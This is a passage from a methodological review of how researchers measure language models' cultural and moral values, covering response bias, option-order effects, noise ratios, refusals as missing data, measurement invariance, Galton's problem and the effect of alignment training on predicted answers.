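Among 20,993 people, those who scored high on the ordinary personality items tended to score low on the reversed ones, with correlations between -0.69 and -0.82 for the five traits. Among the models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. Meyer and colleagues calculate that response bias accounts for 81 to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16% between people. Five of the open models gave the same number for all 300 statements.

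Some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, so general sycophancy does not explain the bias. Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased. The proprietary models had an average bias of 0.23 across the personality and risk measures, compared with 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average person.

The 81 to 90% figure describes differences between models, so it doesn't necessarily mean the bias is large. If all 56 models had nearly the same personality, even a small bias would account for most of the remaining variation. The study also covered personality and risk, so the figure for moral judgments could be different.

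Reversing the scale for every question does not solve the problem, because all the items still point the same way and the bias still can't be separated from the trait. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing it for half of the items but have not tested this. The same reasoning applies to two-option questions. If "refuse" is always option B, a model that favors option B will seem to favor refusing.

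*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on more than 200 two-option dilemmas and scored how often each model chose the option representing a particular value. The models' ranking stayed broadly similar across topics, roles and sampling temperatures, and in both English and Russian. But the order of the options was fixed, and the scored option came second in 129 of the 141 items where the researchers could identify it, so a lasting preference for second options would also produce a stable ranking. A pilot found no substantial effect of order, but its records are incomplete, and the team plans to rerun part of the test with the options swapped.

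Swapping the options seems to be the only practical way to correct for a model's preference for certain positions when testers can reach the model only through a company's servers. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the same position up to 92% of the time. Telling a model that the order is random does not remove the preference, but averaging over all the arrangements does.

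Paraphrasing the questions is another check. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reworded 84 items from a values questionnaire and a personality questionnaire to make it less obvious what each one measured. In all eight models tested, answers to items about the same personality trait became less consistent with each other. A measure of how strongly the answers grouped by trait fell from 0.49 to 0.24. For values, the measure fell only from 0.53 to 0.43, which could be due to chance. Models may therefore give coherent answers partly because they recognize the questionnaire. The words "family honor" in a question could have a similar effect, which a tester can check by describing the same situation without them.

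### Three assumptions about surveys

Khan and colleagues examined three assumptions behind using surveys to measure a model's culture. Stability means the result reflects the model and not the test's format. Extrapolability means a model that resembles a culture on a few issues also resembles it on others. Steerability means a prompt can make the model represent a given culture. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all from 2024 or early 2025.

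To test stability, Khan and colleagues used 180 survey questions with data from 15 countries and put all the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The trivial changes were reversing the order of the options and asking for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries, a standard deviation of 0.114. This comparison is a little harsh on the models, because national averages come from many people and rarely move a whole step on the answer scale. On a four-point scale, one step is worth 0.33, so a model passes 0.114 if it moves one step in the same direction on just over a third of the questions. Still, a tester who places a model among countries is making this same comparison.

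The researchers also had the models rate applicants for technology jobs, using cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten into two versions expressing opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models for reasons before the rating shifted their preference between long-term and short-term thinking by 0.77 on a scale from -1 to 1, but shifted their preferences about hierarchy by only 0.015. Testers therefore can't assume that one judgment is stable because another is.

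To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues had the models answer a survey as people from 65 countries. They grouped the countries using all six of the survey's cultural dimensions, then tried to recover the groups from fewer. With only a few dimensions, the match was close to chance. The same was true of the human data, so the result is a reason for caution about cultural surveys in general. A model that gives Nigerian-sounding advice on marriage may not do so on inheritance.

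The steerability results were worse. When the models had to answer as people from each of 15 countries, their answers were on average 6.1 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. An optimized prompt reduced the ratio to 1.9. In Tao's study, by contrast, GPT-4o closely imitated an average Jordanian. That study compared positions on a two-dimensional map, where errors on separate questions can cancel out, which may explain much of the difference.

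Mazeika and colleagues claimed that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality, ranking lives in Pakistan above those in China and lives in China above those in the United States. Their questions forced the model to choose between saving people in one country and saving people in another. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare every pair of 11 countries from that analysis on two different scales. The model again favored some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but when a five-point scale offered "no preference" in the middle, it chose that option for every pair.

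The forced choices are still meaningful. Developers may have trained GPT-4o to decline such comparisons, and a model that has to allocate scarce medicine might not have a neutral option. But the claim that GPT-4o values lives unequally holds only when the model has to pick a side, and the original conclusion was much broader. In the arranged marriage test, a model that must say "accept" or "refuse" might likewise show a preference that disappears once it can answer that both are reasonable. Testers should run the test both with and without that third option. Khan and colleagues also recommend registering the design in advance, so that nobody can pick the format with the more exciting results afterward.

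### The noise-to-signal ratio

Nguyen and Ahmad turned this kind of instability into a number. For each model m and question q, Nguyen and Ahmad calculate:

NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The first term, σ_seed, is the standard deviation of the model's answers across ten runs of the same prompt with different random seeds. The second, σ_prompt, is the standard deviation across 30 versions of the instructions, which combine three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent. The signal, σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences between models.

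The 12 models and ten questions gave 117 usable model-question pairs. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of them, which is the 42% mentioned earlier. The median ratio was 0.87 and the maximum was 5.56. GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions, and the smaller GPT-4o mini on only two. A change of tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map of world values, as far as the distance between some countries. It moved Qwen2.5 3B by only 0.1.

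Suppose a model's seed noise is 0.3, its prompt noise is 0.6 and the signal is 0.75. Adding the noises gives a ratio of (0.3 + 0.6)/0.75 = 1.2, so the model fails. But if the two kinds of noise are independent, their variances add rather than their standard deviations. The combined noise is then √(0.3² + 0.6²), or about 0.67, and the ratio is 0.89, so the model passes. Nguyen and Ahmad chose addition as an upper limit on the noise, which is cautious if the aim is to avoid trusting a bad measurement. The number of failures, 49, would probably be lower under the other formula.

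The ratio also describes a single answer. Averaging one answer from each of 30 wordings reduces the combined noise in this example from 0.67 to about 0.12 if their errors are independent. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the wordings share.

A deeper objection is that the formula doesn't include countries. Its signal is the spread between models, so real agreement among models raises the ratio of noise to signal. Suppose all 12 models gave similar answers about refusing a marriage, so that the signal fell to 0.2. With the same noise, the ratio would rise from 1.2 to 4.5, even though no model had become less stable. That agreement could be the most important result of the test, especially if people in different countries disagree. Adding one model with unusual answers would increase the signal and make all the others look more reliable. For a claim about cultures, a better signal is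 the spread between human groups, which Khan and colleagues used.

A low ratio for a question can also hide an unstable model. The question of whether homosexuality is justifiable had a median ratio of 0.57, one of the lowest, partly because several models always gave the highest score. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer under 25 of the 29 other versions of the instructions. Testers should report the variation for each model and question alongside any average.

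Nguyen and Ahmad stress that their ratio measures reliability, not validity. For example, a model that answers 7 to every question has no noise, but we can't learn anything about its values from its answers.

### Refusals

Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 versions of the instructions, and AceGPT 7B, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the question on national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad treated the refusals as missing data and left both models off the map. Counting a refusal as zero variation would make a model look perfectly stable, and filling in the midpoint would make it look moderate.

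Models tend to refuse on sensitive subjects, which are often the ones where countries differ most, so a tester who drops the refusals is left with the less controversial questions. It is better to report the refusal rate for each question, language and stated culture, and to show how much the refusals could change the result. If a model approves of rejecting the match in five of ten scenarios, disapproves in two and declines to answer three, its approval rate is 71% of the answers it gave. The rate could have been anywhere from 50% to 80% if it had answered all ten.

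Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the results noisier and hide the refusals. AceGPT sometimes refused to say how important God is, so the researchers first asked about "the role of God". That version had the highest median noise ratio of the ten questions, at 1.45. When they returned to the survey's wording, the ratio fell to 0.95 and the refusals became visible again. Testers who compare a model with survey data should therefore keep the original wording in the main test and use paraphrases as a further check.

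For free-form advice, however, testers should include refusals in the results. If the user in Lagos asks what to do and the model declines to say, that is the advice the user gets. Testers should code "Both choices are reasonable" as an answer, not a refusal.

### Does the question work the same way everywhere?

A model's answers may be stable and free of response bias, but a tester who compares them with a survey is also relying on the survey. The comparison assumes measurement invariance, the property that a question measures the same thing on the same scale in every group. Psychologists often describe an answer like this:

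answer = τ + λ × attitude + noise

The loading λ measures how strongly the answer depends on the attitude, and the intercept τ is the expected answer when the attitude score is zero. Configural invariance means that the same questions belong together in every group. Metric invariance also requires λ to be equal across groups. Scalar invariance requires τ to be equal as well, and comparing group averages is justified only when it holds.

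Suppose a survey asks people in Boston and Lagos to rate, from 1 to 10, how acceptable it is to refuse a spouse their family has found. The average attitude is 5 in both cities, and answers rise by one point for each point of attitude (λ = 1). If people in Lagos avoid high numbers, the baseline τ might be 0 there and 1 in Boston, so the average answers would be 5 and 6. A model that answers 6 would look closer to Boston, even though the average attitude is the same in both cities.

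Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. According to Didenko and colleagues, the political scientist Christian Welzel and several others consider strict invariance too demanding a requirement for comparing countries, while Meuleman and colleagues reply that ignoring it distorts the conclusions. The dispute affects the testing of models because GYROval scores them partly on Welzel's index of emancipative values, which covers attitudes to autonomy, choice, equality and having a say. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Sokolov, which found that the index is not invariant across countries and that only the part about choice, on subjects such as abortion and divorce, was equivalent.

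Someone who agrees with Welzel can argue that a country's score is still useful if it predicts what it should, such as the country's laws on divorce. This defense works best for large differences between many countries. It is much weaker for a claim that a model is slightly closer to Finland than to Sweden, because a small difference in how people use the scale could reverse the order.

Comparing a model with people also requires invariance, and the evidence for it is discouraging. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers fill in a Lithuanian workplace survey as if they were real employees. The standard deviation of a typical person's answers was 1.19 points on the response scale, compared with 0.79 for the models. On the questions about engagement at work, ten models' answers matched the human pattern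 of which items belong together no better than shuffled items would. A score of 4 from a model may therefore mean something different from a 4 given by a person, even in the same language.

Testers can reduce the problem by comparing judgments within each group. For example, they can check whether people in Lagos and people in Boston both rate refusing the match two points above eloping with someone else. A difference in τ between the groups cancels out of this comparison. A difference in λ can change the size of the gap between the two judgments, but not their order as long as λ is positive. Control items can also help. If raters in Lagos score every control one point below raters in Boston, the difference probably comes from how they use the scale, so a one-point difference on the marriage question is not evidence that the two groups disagree.

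## Telling shared values from shared exposure

Suppose adults in all twelve countries find the model's advice on the arranged marriage reasonable, and the controls show that they understood it. The agreement could come from common psychology, if people everywhere want a say in whom they marry. It could also come from common circumstances. Young people who earn their own wages depend less on relatives, so each society might have reached the same view separately. Or it could come from contact, because people in all twelve countries have seen the same films and asked the same chatbots for advice.

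Counting societies doesn't distinguish shared values from shared exposure. A survey would find both smiling and dogs almost everywhere, but smiling seems to be innate, while dogs are widespread because people took them everywhere.

Agreement that arose through contact can still be evidence, since people often borrow an idea because it is good. But a judgment that spread this way may not hold among people who have had little such contact. And if people in twelve countries took a view from the same source, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

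### An exposure gradient in the Amazon

The 2016 chord experiment compared whole groups, such as Tsimane' villagers and residents of La Paz, who differ in much more than the music they have heard. In 2025, McPherson-McNato, Undurraga and colleagues instead measured each person's exposure (*Preferences for consonance are evident in Indigenous Amazonians*). Roads, schools and mobile phones had reached some Tsimane' villagers but not others, so contact with the rest of the world varied widely within one society.

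The team asked each villager 16 questions. Four were about access to towns, four about work, trade, Spanish and schooling, four about electricity and devices, and four about church and music. Each answer was worth between 0 and 1 point, so the index of global integration ran from 0 to 16. The questions were broad because the researchers doubted that a survey could measure exposure to Western music accurately.

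Researchers split 107 villagers into two groups at the median score of 6.08. They also tested people in San Borja (a small town), Santa Cruz (Bolivia's largest city), and Boston.

| Group | People | Average index | Preference for consonant intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less integrated villagers | 52 | 4.2 | Not detectable (p = .32) |
| More integrated villagers | 55 | 8.1 | Small (p = .03) |
| Tsimane' living in San Borja | 26 | 10.7 | Clear (p < .0001) |
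| Other residents of San Borja | 42 | Not measured | Modest (p < .01) |
| Residents of Santa Cruz | 28 | Not measured | Strong (p < .001) |
| Residents of Boston | 32 | Not measured | Strong (p < .0001) |

The new experiment addressed two weaknesses of the old one. It included the octave, and it alternated consonant and dissonant intervals by size, so a preference for wide intervals could no longer be mistaken for a preference for consonance.

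The first two rows do not show that exposure creates the preference, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ. The preference in the more integrated half was about 2.2 times its standard error (p = .03), and the preference in the other half was about 1.0 times its own (p = .32). If the two standard errors are equal, the preferences differ by 1.2 standard errors. That difference is smaller than its own uncertainty of √2, or about 1.4, standard errors, so chance could easily have produced it. The team's direct test of the difference, an interaction test, gave p = .31. For chords of three or four notes, it gave p = .60.

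The halves did differ in their preference for harmonic tones, in which all the component frequencies are whole-number multiples of one base frequency. Researchers connect this property with consonance. The more integrated villagers preferred harmonic tones to tones with shifted components (p < .001), while the less integrated villagers showed no significant preference (p = .19). The difference between the groups was significant (interaction p = .0003). This is the study's best evidence that exposure matters within the villages. However, a pilot study with 99 villagers in 2018 had found no such preference in either group.

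McPherson-McNato and colleagues defend their conclusion by noting that the more integrated half showed a preference in all three consonance experiments, that they had preregistered the analysis, and that the pilot gave similar results for intervals and chords. They consider this consistency very unlikely to be chance. These points give the conclusion some support, but the three experiments tested the same people, so their results are not independent, and the interaction for intervals was not significant in the pilot either (p = .13).

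The Tsimane' who had moved to San Borja provide better support, because their preference was stronger. They may differ from villagers in other ways, though, since most were council members, teachers, construction workers or their relatives.

In another control, both halves clearly preferred laughter to gasps, but the size of that preference varied with integration. If integrated villagers gave more extreme ratings in general, that could also have produced some of the other differences. The control with smooth and rough tones makes this explanation unlikely, because the two halves gave almost identical results (p = .99).

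The researchers warn that globalization could cause cross-cultural studies to overestimate how much is universal. They have already seen the conditions for this in Mara, a village from their earlier publications that got solar panels and phone service between 2019 and 2021. A team that first visited ten years from now might find that the villagers like the same chords as Bostonians and conclude that people everywhere have always liked them.

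### A gradient for value judgments

Testers can apply the same method to advice. They would score each person's exposure and check whether acceptance of the advice falls as exposure does. If 80% of the most exposed people in Nigeria accept it and 75% of the least exposed do, shared exposure is a poor explanation for the agreement. If only 30% of the least exposed accept it, the agreement depends on exposure or on something correlated with it.

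Using people's exact integration scores is better than splitting them at the median. In the Tsimane' study, villagers scoring 6.0 and 6.2 fell into different groups, while those scoring 6.2 and 10 counted as equally integrated.

The harder problem is that contact and circumstances tend to change together. The Tsimane' team repeated its analysis twice, once with only the 11 economic questions and once with only the five about radio, church and music. The two scores were correlated (0.39) and gave similar results, so we can't tell from the study which experiences mattered. In the arranged-marriage example, testers could score people's exposure to foreign media and their financial independence separately, then look for people who are high on one and low on the other. Examples would be a market trader who earns her own money but watches only local films, and a student who watches American series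 all day and lives on her parents' money.

### Galton's problem

Societies can also resemble each other because they were in contact long before films and phones. In the late 1880s, the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies, and Francis Galton asked how many of those societies were independent cases. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that linguists who look for language universals face the same problem.

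Suppose ten related societies all let a daughter refuse a proposed marriage. If their common ancestor already did, the custom arose only once. A phylogenetic analysis accounts for this by starting with a family tree, usually of languages, since people tend to inherit customs along with a language. It then estimates how often the custom appeared and disappeared along the branches, instead of counting the societies that have it.

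This takes much guesswork, as the 2015 count of musical features shows. Family trees represent borrowing badly, so the researchers left out 103 of the 304 recordings that showed signs of it, such as Christian hymns in Polynesia. The remaining 201 came from 25 language families. Linguists don't agree on how these families are related, so the researchers joined them all at one root and tried four assumptions about the lengths of the branches. The four sets of estimates correlated at above 0.9, which suggests that the choice of branch lengths made little difference to the results.

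A simpler calculation shows how much information is lost. If n countries fall into equal regions of m countries each, and ρ is the correlation between countries in the same region, then the effective number of independent countries is:

n / (1 + (m - 1)ρ)

For 40 countries split evenly among five regions, with a correlation of 0.5 within regions, the effective sample size is 40 / (1 + 7 × 0.5) = 40/4.5, or about 9. With no correlation it would be 40, and with a perfect correlation it would be 5, one for each region.

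Suppose a majority accepts the advice in 30 of the 40 countries, or 75%. If the countries are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all countries is roughly 62% to 88%. If the 40 countries provide only as much evidence as nine independent ones, the lower end falls to about 47%, and we can no longer conclude that majorities in most countries would accept the advice.

Adding countries from the same regions barely helps. Eighty countries in the same five regions would be equivalent to 9.4 independent ones, and adding more countries in those regions could never raise that figure above 10. Forty countries spread evenly across ten regions would be equivalent to 16. Testers with a fixed budget should therefore cover more regions before adding countries within each region.

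The formula assumes that regions are independent, which is doubtful when people in all of them watch the same films. But Galton's problem does not affect every claim. A survey can establish that at least 60% of adults in each of twelve countries find the advice reasonable, even if those countries influenced each other. The problem arises when someone uses the twelve countries as evidence about the rest of the world, or about why people agree.

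### One model in many languages

A model's answers in 20 languages all come from the same parameters, so they are much less independent than the views of 20 peoples. Models also represent some languages more similarly than others. *Similarity All The Way Up* (2026) compared these similarities with a language family tree that linguists had estimated statistically. The similarities reproduced much of the tree, and the match was closer in models explicitly trained to be multilingual. The same advice in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese should therefore count as fewer than three confirmations.

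English may also influence the answers in every other language. Testers can check this by ranking languages by their share of the training text and comparing the answers in each with the English ones. Suppose a model advises against the marriage in English, Russian and Yoruba. It was probably trained on enough Russian to pick up the views of Russian speakers, but on so little Yoruba that its Yoruba answers depend heavily on what it learned from English. If the languages with the least text match English most closely, the agreement probably comes from English, but that explanation is weaker if well-covered languages match just as closely. Testers should leave out any language in which the model fails the control items, because a model that barely understands Yoruba will give erratic answers that don't match those in any other language.

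This design needs a model with public training data, such as OLMo 2. Farid and colleagues came close to this design when they traced that model's moral explanations to matching web pages. Most of the pages were in the language of the answer, but the ten that matched most often for Arabic and Hindi were mainly in English. The models had also agreed least with local judgments in those two languages. This result fits the idea that English fills gaps in other languages' training data, but the researchers did not test whether a language's share of the data predicts a model's answers in that language.

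A model may not reason in the language of the question. It might read a question in Yoruba, reason in English and translate the verdict back. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) points out that most tests change only the language of the prompt, or change the prompt and reasoning languages together. Testers can separate the two by asking in each language and telling the model which language to reason in. The distinction matters for people too, since bilinguals sometimes make more utilitarian judgments in a foreign language.

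A language is also a poor stand-in for a country, so *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) includes several countries per language. It tests GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models in English for Britain, Kenya and the United States, and in Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. A test with only one country per language could not detect a model that gives the same answers for Kenya as for Britain.

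Tests with few languages can also miss real effects. *Clash of Languages* (2026) estimated where models place the neutral point on political topics in 16 languages and compared these estimates with the World Values Survey. None of the 11 topics with suitable survey data showed a significant correlation. With 16 languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant in a single test, and higher after correcting for 11 tests. The models could therefore have reflected speakers' values moderately well without the study detecting it.

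### Models from different countries

Agreement between models is also weak evidence if they learned from the same text or from each other. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models, including Kimi K2, Qwen3-235B, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The models answered a questionnaire about moral values and 19 survey questions on whether things such as divorce and the death penalty are justifiable. The researchers measured how closely each model's pattern of high and low ratings matched those of Chinese and American respondents, with 1 meaning an identical pattern.

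All 20 models were closer to the Americans. The difference averaged 0.30 on the survey questions and was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models than for the American ones. On the moral questionnaire, the models' origin had no detectable effect. Asking in Chinese or telling a model it was Chinese helped only slightly.

The questionnaire result needs some caution because even the average of the Chinese respondents' own ratings matched individual Americans slightly better than individual Chinese people. Americans may therefore have been easier to match. However, Haslett and colleagues found that every model tilted towards Americans substantially more than the Chinese average did. The survey questions did not have this problem.

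The finding agrees with the earlier result that three Qwen models were on the same side of the values map as Western ones, though not with the study that found Chinese models put harmony first. Haslett's team can only speculate about the cause, but suggests English text, which makes up about half of the web, along with standard training methods and distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek distilled GPT models.

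Distillation would be the counterpart of borrowing between societies, and it can pass on values even when the training data doesn't discuss them. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to favor the majority answers of opposing American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. These teachers then answered 5,000 questions from each of three sets, on school mathematics, general knowledge and the meaning of pronouns, and their answers were used to train small Llama, Qwen and OLMo models as students. In every combination, the students of opposing teachers leaned in their teachers' directions, even though none of the training questions asked for an opinion.

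A Chinese model that learned mathematics from an American one could therefore have picked up some American views on marriage, although the experiment involved only small models and American opinions. When two models agree, a tester should ask whether one learned from the other, but developers often keep this secret.

Testers could try to correct for this with a family tree of models. PhyloLM estimates such a tree from outputs alone, treating prompts like genes and the first few characters of each reply like variants of those genes. But the tree may miss relevant similarities between models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) applied PhyloLM to 30 models to test whether it helped predict which would give the same wrong answers. PhyloLM added nothing to the predictions from the study's own measure of how differently two models produce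 their answers. This may be because the first characters of a chatbot's reply are mostly a standard opening.

The formula for countries gives a rough correction that doesn't require a tree. If 12 models come from four developers, with three models each and a correlation of 0.8 between models from the same developer, they count as 12 / (1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 4.6 independent models. If the developers also learned from each other's models, the 12 models count as fewer.

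### Before and after alignment training

Developers could also create agreement in the later stages of training. The cleanest check is to test one model before and after each stage. Comparing an old model with a new one does not isolate the effect of a stage. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi and Papadopoulou, 2025) found that models such as GPT-4o matched moral surveys much better than GPT-2 and other early models, but those models also differed in size, data and age.

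*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) followed a single model from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B through the stages of Tulu 3, an openly documented series built on it. The model received short descriptions of real survey respondents from 12 countries and predicted their answers to six questions. Ziaei divided the spread of the predictions by the spread of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the simulated people varied as much as the real ones.

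| Stage | Accuracy | Spread in five WEIRD countries | Spread in seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After example answers | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After training on checkable tasks | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-trained version, then trained on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Most of the uniformity appeared when the model learned from example answers, and it was much stronger for the non-WEIRD countries. In the last version, the predictions for Nigeria had only 11% of the spread of the real answers. On whether a man may beat his wife, that version predicted "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents who answered, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. A tester who saw only these predictions would think people across the countries agreed.

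The base model is a weaker reference point than it appears in the table. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6%, so the base model's wide spread may be partly noise rather than knowledge of how people differ. The gap between the two groups of countries was also small or absent in Qwen 3.5 9B. Ziaei tested prediction, so the results don't show whether the model's own advice became more uniform.

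Liu and colleagues show how training can exaggerate agreement in a model's answers. They varied the share of training examples that expressed one group's opinion from 0 to 100%. When models answered directly, their answers on the trained topics were more one-sided than the examples. When models reasoned before answering, the exaggeration largely disappeared. If two developers separately collected data in which 60% of people favored refusing the match, both could therefore end up with models that recommend refusal far more than 60% of the time. The agreement between those models would be weak evidence of what the other 40% of people think.

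A model's leaning can also survive later attempts to remove it. In the same study, a one-sided model stayed close to its original position after training on balanced preference data, but returned to the middle after training on balanced example answers.

### Do languages carry experience of institutions?

Shared circumstances are harder to study than contact, because a tester has to specify which circumstances should matter and for which judgments. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, did this for corruption and the rule of law. Where officials steal tax money, evading tax may seem more forgivable. If people express this view often enough, a model could learn it along with the language and judge tax evasion more leniently in Bengali than in Danish.

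The study used nine languages, from Danish, whose speakers live with very little corruption, to Bengali, whose speakers live with a lot. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, rated how acceptable various actions were. The institutional stories involved matters such as bribes, tax and whistleblowing. The control stories involved private matters, such as lying to a friend, where the quality of government should make no difference. (Unlike the control items described earlier, these did not need to have the same answer everywhere.)

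For each of the 36 pairs of the nine languages, Powdthavee calculated an institutional distance from indices of corruption, rule of law and press freedom, and a moral distance from the difference in the models' ratings. If institutions affect the ratings, the two sets of distances should match only for the institutional stories.

The 36 pairs are not independent. Danish, for example, appears in eight of them. The study therefore used a Mantel test, which shuffles the language labels in one table thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled table matches the other as well as the original did.

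In the first experiment, which produced 48,128 usable ratings, the stories stated the institutional problem explicitly. Ratings varied no more between languages for institutional stories than for control stories, and the correlation between the distances was not significant (r = 0.376, p = .101). Language accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation in ratings.

Powdthavee suspected that words like "bribe" trigger the same trained response in every language. The second experiment therefore added ambiguous versions of the stories, which hinted at the problem without naming it. Ratings of the ambiguous versions varied more between languages than ratings of the control stories did (p = .007), while ratings of the explicit versions did not (p = .142). As in the Tsimane' study, a significant result alongside a nonsignificant one doesn't establish a difference between the two, and the planned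 comparison of ambiguous with explicit stories was not significant (p = .086). Translation may also have contributed to the variation. Ratings for the explicit and control stories were averaged over two translations in each language, but the ambiguous stories had only one, so the quirks of a single translation could have had more effect.

The distances were not significantly correlated for the ambiguous stories either (r = 0.158, p = .206). When Powdthavee left out Chinese, the correlation rose to 0.517 (p = .033). The argument for leaving it out is that models' answers in Chinese follow Western views, as Haslett's team found, and that DeepSeek seems to moderate political content in Chinese. But Western views may well influence answers in Hindi and Bengali too, and Powdthavee made the decision after seeing the data. Powdthavee describes the result as a hypothesis for future studies to test.

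One planned test did succeed, with a better match for ambiguous stories than for explicit ones (p = .036). However, this p-value is what the formula gives when the 36 language pairs are treated as independent, a mistake the Mantel test is designed to avoid. The pairs come from only nine languages, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

Galton's problem makes the effective sample smaller still. Danish and English are related languages from countries with fairly reliable institutions, and Hindi and Bengali are related languages from neighboring countries with weaker ones. A match between the distances could therefore reflect how closely the languages are related. A better sample would include related languages whose speakers live under very different institutions, and unrelated languages whose speakers live under similar ones.

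The study offers little support for the idea that models learn institutional experience from a language, but it does not rule the idea out. The before-and-after design can test Powdthavee's explanation that alignment training suppresses the missing effect. If the explanation is right, a base model should judge an openly described bribe more leniently in Bengali than in Danish, and the difference should shrink after alignment training.

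## Comparing the answers statistically

An average of 2.5 on a four-point scale could mean that everyone in a group answered 2 or 3, or that half answered 1 and half answered 4. Advice that suits the first group might suit nobody in the second. Testers should therefore compare the distributions of answers before comparing averages.

### Distributions and single answers

Suppose people in Boston and Lagos say how acceptable it is to refuse the match, from 1 (never) to 4 (always). The shares choosing each option are p = (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) in Boston and q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) in Lagos. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, m = (p + q)/2:

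JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Here m is 0.25 for every option. The sum for Boston is 0.1 log₂ 0.4 + 0.2 log₂ 0.8 + 0.3 log₂ 1.2 + 0.4 log₂ 1.6, which is about 0.15. Lagos has the same shares in reverse order, so its sum is the same, and the divergence is about 0.15 bits. The divergence reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the two groups have no answers in common.

Some studies report the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.39 in this example. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) abbreviates the distance as "JSD", which usually stands for the divergence. Readers should therefore check which measure a paper uses before comparing its figures with another's.

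The divergence ignores the order of the options. If everyone in Boston answered 4, the divergence would be 1 whether everyone in Lagos answered 3 or 1. The Wasserstein distance measures how far answers have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it would be 1 point in the first case and 3 in the second. Neither measure shows which group approves more. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) therefore adds a signed gap, the difference between the average answers divided by the range of the scale. If the averages on a scale from 1 to 4 were 3 in Boston and 2 in Lagos, the gap would be a third of the range.

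The divergence is misleading when a model always gives the same answer. Suppose a model answers 4 every time, the most popular answer in Boston. Its divergence from Boston is 0.40, which is higher than Lagos's divergence from Boston, even though Lagos leans the opposite way. For such a model, the divergence depends only on the share of people who chose the same answer, and it would fall to 0.05 if 90% of them had. The score then mostly reflects how much people disagree with each other. Aligned models often give the same answer repeatedly, as Claude Sonnet 4 did on most questions in Pourdavood's study.

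A single judgment and a predicted distribution therefore need different scores. Testers can score a judgment by the share of people who gave the same answer, here 40% in Boston and 10% in Lagos. They can score a prediction by the divergence between the model's estimated shares and the real ones.

A model can also fit each country fairly well and still lose the differences between countries. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, using real answers from six countries to six World Values Survey questions. They moved each country's distribution of answers a fifth of the way towards the six-country average. This removed 38% of the divergence between countries, but the error it introduced was only 0.5% of the typical error of the language models they tested.

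They then had four open models, including Qwen3.5 27B, answer as invented people. Detailed personas usually gave the best fit to each country but kept only 14 to 59% of the real divergence between countries. This may be partly because the researchers drew the personas' traits from the same list for every country. Prompts that gave only the country exaggerated the divergence, producing 184 to 501% of the real amount. Models repeating the same answer could explain much of that. If a model always answers 3 as a German and 4 as an Indian, the divergence between the two countries is at its maximum even though the answers are only one step apart.

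### A ceiling from people

No model can be expected to match a survey perfectly, because a second survey of the same group would give slightly different results. Testers can estimate this variation by splitting each group in half at random and checking how well one half predicts the other. On a four-point question, two random halves of 50 people each will differ by about 0.02 bits on average by chance. A model that comes this close to one half predicts it as well as the other half does.

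For average ratings, testers can correlate the two halves' averages across countries. Each half has only half the people, so the correlation r understates the reliability of the full sample. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects this:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

If r is 0.68, the reliability is 0.81. The ceiling is the square root of the reliability, 0.90, which is the correlation the countries' true averages would have with the surveyed averages.

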